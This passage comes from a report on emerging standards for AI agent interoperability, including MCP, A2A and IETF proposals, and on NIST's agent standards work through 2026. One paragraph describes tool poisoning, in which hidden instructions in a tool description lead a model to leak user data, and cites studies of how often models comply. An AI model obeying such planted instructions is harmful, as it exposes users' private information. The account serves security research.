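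In the tax example, the user could have reason to worry even if every message were correct. One problem is **identity**. The specialist can sign its Agent Card, much as a car signs its brake warnings, but signing is optional, and the assistant has to know whose key it is. An agent can also sign a card that greatly exaggerates its skill at tax law.

At the IETF session, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an agent's sessions end and its credentials expire, so a record of its actions is useful only if someone can still work out who was responsible for the agent.

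**Delegated permission** is harder. The user may let the specialist read last year's tax return but not file a new one, and may want the same limit to apply to any agent the specialist passes work to. OAuth permissions can express such a limit between one client and one server. A2A can pass a request for permission back up a chain of agents, but it has no standard way to pass the user's limits down. Its specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. Stephen Farrell told the IETF session that the authorisation information would be very complicated, and that nobody had built a proof of concept showing how to handle it safely. Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy but revoking one is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

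Agents also need **shared meaning**, or semantic interoperability, one of the five kinds of interoperability that ISO and IEC define. An MCP server can declare that it returns a number called `rate_percent`, and the client can check that it did. That doesn't establish whether a tax rate of 8 includes local taxes or only the state's. A description in plain English may settle this, and language models are quite good at reading such descriptions. This is an advantage over the software of 2002, which needed a formal ontology, but it also creates a security problem.

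An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls anything. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The description of a tax-rate tool could tell the model to include the user's home address in every call. For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 1,899 open-source MCP servers with a general code scanner and one made for MCP. They found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, and tool poisoning in 5.5% of those they checked for it.

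In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 AI models against such attacks, using 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 real MCP servers. The most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, did what the attacker wanted in 72.8% of cases, and the model that refused most often refused less than 3% of the time. These models are now old, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. But the weakness comes from how agents choose tools, and formatting messages correctly does not prevent it. MCP now requires clients to distrust the labels describing a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server, but each client must decide which servers to trust.

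### Fast projects or formal consensus

Supporters of the open-source projects can point to working software. At the IETF session, Santosh Pallagatti noted that MCP and A2A already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked why their communities would rebuild on top of a new IETF layer. Farrell suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Another participant, Grace Rachmany, thought what the proposers called fragmentation might just be early experimentation.

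A project like MCP can change direction quickly. Its July release, eight months after the previous version, removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions because developers wanted servers that were easier to run at scale. Five days earlier, engineers in Vienna had proposed a new session layer for agents. The two groups meant somewhat different things by "session", but a committee that spent two years on the subject could easily have standardised something developers no longer wanted.

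Rapid change causes problems for everyone who builds on the protocol. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details. MCP's maintainers have responded to this problem by promising to keep outdated features working for at least twelve months. That may be long enough for a web company, but a hospital or a tax authority might want to keep a system for ten years.

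The other argument for formal standards is that agents from companies that don't know each other need stronger guarantees than a popular project may offer. Cullen Jennings of Cisco wanted security well beyond current practice, and saw the IETF's rigour on privacy and security as a reason to develop the standards there. Zahed and colleagues argue that current protocols support basic messaging and access to tools but lack the foundations for open, resilient use across the internet.

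The two sides overlap a lot. Cisco helped found the A2A project, Huawei uses A2A in its phones, and Alibaba joined the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026. Engineers from all three companies also helped present the IETF proposal, and someone from the MCP project submitted a change to the proposed charter. In January, Raggett (2026) wrote on a W3C mailing list that the planned IETF group would probably use existing protocols such as A2A as its baseline.

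The case for formal bodies setting the rules is stronger for identity and permission, which have to work across every agent protocol and where mistakes are damaging and hard to undo. MCP already takes its login system from the IETF's OAuth work, and A2A uses an IETF format to sign Agent Cards. The case for a new session layer is weaker while so few people are offering to build it. For the messages themselves, formal approval can also come after wide use. In 2021, ISO and IEC published SPDX, a Linux Foundation format already in wide use for listing the components of a piece of software, as ISO/IEC 5962.

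## Did the US government act on the networking priority after 2019?

NIST carried out much of the 2019 plan, but its main follow-up work dealt with trustworthiness, risk, testing and documentation. Communication between AI systems became a clear priority only in February 2026, when NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. By December, NIST had asked for comments on agents, held a workshop and published blog posts, but had apparently released no standard or guideline on how agents should exchange messages.

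### The report to Congress

A House committee asked the Commerce Department what it had done to carry out the 2019 plan. The department's answer, NIST's *A Report to Congress*, is dated 1 March 2022 and covers each of the plan's four main recommendations.

The government made its clearest progress on coordination. An interagency subcommittee created the post of federal AI standards coordinator and chose Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The coordinator gathers agencies' needs and analyses whether current standards work meets them. In April 2021, the government also set up an interagency working group on AI standards.

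Tabassi then sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all said AI was relevant to their work, but they had little direct involvement in writing AI standards, and some lacked the resources to do more. Several wanted help with large datasets, risk management, contract language, and checks that products meet a standard. None of the needs NIST named concerned communication between AI systems, though NIST didn't present the list as complete.

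The word "networking" appears in the report's main text only in the name of a subcommittee whose members answered the questionnaire. "Interoperable" appears once, in a passage about biomedical data at the National Institutes of Health. The closest match to the plan's vehicle-radio example is a NIST study of whether to start a project on the security of AI in semi-autonomous vehicles.

This is partly because NIST organised the report by recommendation, and the plan had made none specific to networking, so the topic had no obvious place in the report. Congress had also given NIST other work through the defence authorisation law for 2021, which required the agency to support standards for trustworthy AI and for testing training data for bias, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

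### New lists of priorities

NIST published that framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital could use it to consider what happens if the link to a diagnostic AI fails, but it isn't a communication standard. NIST planned to align it with ISO/IEC documents on terminology, trustworthiness, governance, management systems, life cycles and impact assessment.

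In spring 2024, NIST wrote on its AI standards page that it was tracking opportunities "based on priorities outlined in" the 2019 plan. Networking was therefore still formally a priority, although NIST didn't mention any work on it there.

By then NIST was writing another plan, on global engagement, under an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The agency released a draft in April 2024 and the final version, NIST AI 100-5, in July. The standards page does not list networking among the subjects the plan might address.

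In a March 2026 webinar, NIST sorted its priorities into topics ready for standards, topics needing more scientific work, and topics needing significant foundational work. The slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, give examples of each. The table matches both sets of topics to the 2019 plan's nine areas as closely as their wording allows.

| Area in the 2019 plan | Possible subjects of the global plan (spring 2024) | Priorities named in March 2026 |
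|---|---|---|
| Terminology and concepts | Terminology | Terminology (ready) |
| Data and knowledge | Data handling and protection | Datasets for testing (more scientific work) |
| People's interaction with AI | None | Interaction design for decision-making (foundational work) |
| Metrics | None | Metrics for testing (ready) |
| Performance testing and reporting | Verification and assurance | Testing methods (ready) |
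| Safety | None | None |
| Risk management | Risk management | None |
| Trustworthiness | Trustworthiness | Security, privacy and transparency (ready); explainability (foundational work) |
| Networking | None | None |

Only safety and networking are missing from both later lists, and safety arguably belongs under trustworthiness, so networking is the only 2019 area with no clear successor. The March 2026 list isn't conclusive, though, because NIST shortened it and ended the group of ready topics with an ellipsis. It also omits risk management, even though NIST has a framework for it.

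The list does show that NIST revised its views on readiness. In 2019, it counted both networking and human interaction among the areas "more primed" for standards. By 2026, it thought at least one part of human interaction needed significant foundational work. NIST gave no similar reassessment of networking.

### First drafts for other people's committees

In 2025, NIST began a pilot project called "zero drafts", which is meant to speed up the writing of standards and involve more people in it. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a full draft. It then submits the draft to a standards body, whose members can revise it under their usual rules.

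This could have been a convenient way to start a standard for communication between AI systems. NIST initially offered four topics:

- documentation of AI datasets and models
- testing and evaluation
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content
- concepts and terms for the structures of AI systems and the people involved

NIST took up the first two. The last might have produced a shared vocabulary for the components of an AI system, but not a protocol. By late March 2026, NIST had released outlines on documentation and testing but was still working on the full drafts.

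NIST's work inside SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had a similar emphasis. The webinar slides list contributions on terminology, synthetic data, reliability, performance metrics and software testing. The project closest to a communication standard is a common data format for reporting AI incidents, for which NIST supplies an editor. It would help organisations share reports about AI failures, but it wouldn't let one AI system pass work to another.

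### An initiative for AI agents

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. Much of its work is testing advanced AI models.

NIST's stated reason for the initiative was that agents could already work for hours, write code and shop, but were only useful if they could interact with outside systems and internal data. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without reliable agents and interoperability, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". NIST also wanted to cement American dominance in AI.

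The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

| Pillar | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in standards and writes voluntary guidelines. With other agencies, it works to maintain US leadership in international standards bodies. |
| Community-led protocols | NIST identifies and reduces barriers to interoperable agent protocols. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds open-source projects, including agent protocols. |
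| Research | NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that can inform protocols. |

The second pillar is the government's most direct commitment since the 2019 plan to communication among AI components. NIST committed to helping others write protocols but did not promise one of its own. Neither the announcement nor the initiative's page mentions MCP or A2A.

CAISI runs the initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, NSF and other agencies. CAISI's own position has since become less settled. Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that President Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*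 (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The new mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, but it focuses on security and national security testing and doesn't mention interoperability.

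### Questions, answers and a planned project

NIST had issued two requests for comment before it launched the initiative, which brought them under one name. In the first, CAISI asked what new threats AI agents face, how to measure their security, and how to limit and monitor their access. It received about 400 responses, according to a March update for NIST's advisory committee. NIST (2026) also listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming". CAISI hosted a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools.

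NIST and the White House science office planned the listening sessions as virtual roundtables on what was stopping healthcare, finance and education from adopting AI. NIST wanted the sessions to produce a roadmap of evaluation projects that would lower those barriers. Incompatible systems could well come up in a discussion with hospitals, but NIST did not design the sessions to compare agent protocols.

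The March update covers all this work without naming the initiative, which NIST had launched the month before. It puts the request for comment and the workshop under the heading "Securing AI Agent Systems", and applies the word "interoperable" only to techniques and metrics for developing AI. This suggests NIST was approaching agents mainly as a security problem.

The second request came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products to show companies how to apply security standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building such examples for AI agents.

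A company that gives an agent access to its calendars and internal documents has to decide which permissions the agent needs, although nobody can fully predict what it will do. If the agent later deletes a file, the company also needs a record of which agent did it and who authorised it. Booth and colleagues asked how to handle both problems, how an agent can prove that it is acting for someone, and how to limit the damage from malicious instructions.

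They were considering MCP, OAuth and four other standards or frameworks for managing identity and access. A2A was not on the list, though they invited suggestions. They limited the first stage to agents inside businesses and excluded "external agents from untrusted sources", so it would not cover an assistant that consults an unfamiliar company's tax agent. Starting there is sensible because a company can control its own agents more easily, but it postpones the case where shared standards matter most.

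The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those responses. It mainly argued that companies were repeating old security mistakes with new software. People were giving agents their own passwords, keys that lasted too long and far more access than the job required. Asking a person to approve every step didn't solve this, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

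NIST recommended giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It thought existing standards could already do much of this. For chains of agents, it pointed to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is still in development. These tokens are meant to carry information about the original permission along the chain, so that each agent can pass on less authority than it received. That would help make a user's limits apply to every agent further down the chain, a problem A2A leaves open.

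One commenter on the post, from Hushmesh, doubted that improving existing identity systems would be enough. The commenter argued that when agents from several organisations work together, each organisation has to trust the others' staff, key management and infrastructure, and these dependencies accumulate. Hushmesh is working on a different approach, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the objection is strongest for agents from outside the business, the case that NIST had postponed.

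Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series, came out in October. The demonstration project was still listed as "planned" in the description of a talk Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November.

As of early December 2026, the guidelines on agent security do not appear in the news list on CAISSI's section of the NIST website. Recent items include key practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift" from AI.

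### The interoperability profile

Some websites attribute a more specific plan to NIST. Meta Intelligence claims that the initiative uses A2A and MCP as baselines for interoperability, and that NIST will release the first version of an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026. A profile is usually a document that selects parts of existing standards and explains how to use them together. For agents, it might specify a version of A2A, a login method and a minimum set of security checks.

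NIST's launch announcement and the initiative's page mention no such profile, and CAISSI's news list for early December doesn't include one. Meta Intelligence also lists the three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which aren't the pillars NIST announced. The claim looks unreliable, though NIST could still publish a profile, and the first pillar's voluntary guidelines might develop into something similar.

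### Was this the 2019 priority again?

NIST did not mention the 2019 plan in the launch announcement, on the initiative's page or in the identity paper. The webinar slides on standards priorities do not mention it either.

Some of the same institutions are still involved. The Information Technology Laboratory supplied the first federal AI standards coordinator and now helps run the initiative, and the working group from 2021 gives input on the zero drafts. NIST also still prefers to build on existing standards and let industry lead. But these arrangements would apply to any subject in AI standards, so they aren't evidence that NIST was returning to networking in particular.

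NIST's reasons also changed. It asked for no research on networking in 2019, but in 2026 it made research one of the initiative's three pillars because agents that act for people raise questions about identity and permission that ordinary network standards don't settle. The initiative is much closer to Philip Ashlock's 2019 proposal for "interconnection protocols" than to anything in the final 2019 plan, though nothing indicates that NIST had it in mind. NIST most likely returned to the subject because companies had started using agents.

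The long gap may reflect a lack of remaining work rather than neglect by NIST. If "networking" meant links between devices, NIST had little left to do, because the plan described communications standards as well established and left most standards-making to industry. The agencies' answers to the 2021 questionnaire also fit this explanation, since NIST reported no demand for networking standards. The Federal Communications Commission did replace the radio technology in NIST's one example, but not as part of any AI standards policy.

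This explanation is weaker for exchange between AI components. In 2019, the Information Technology Industry Council asked for a separate row on interoperability, but NIST did not address the subject in the report to Congress or the zero drafts. The delay probably did little harm to message formats, because few companies had agents to connect before 2024, and a protocol from 2020 might have been as little used as the FIPA agent language of 2002. An earlier start would have helped more with identity and permission, because people were already commonly sharing their own passwords with agents by the time NIST published its advice in August 2026.
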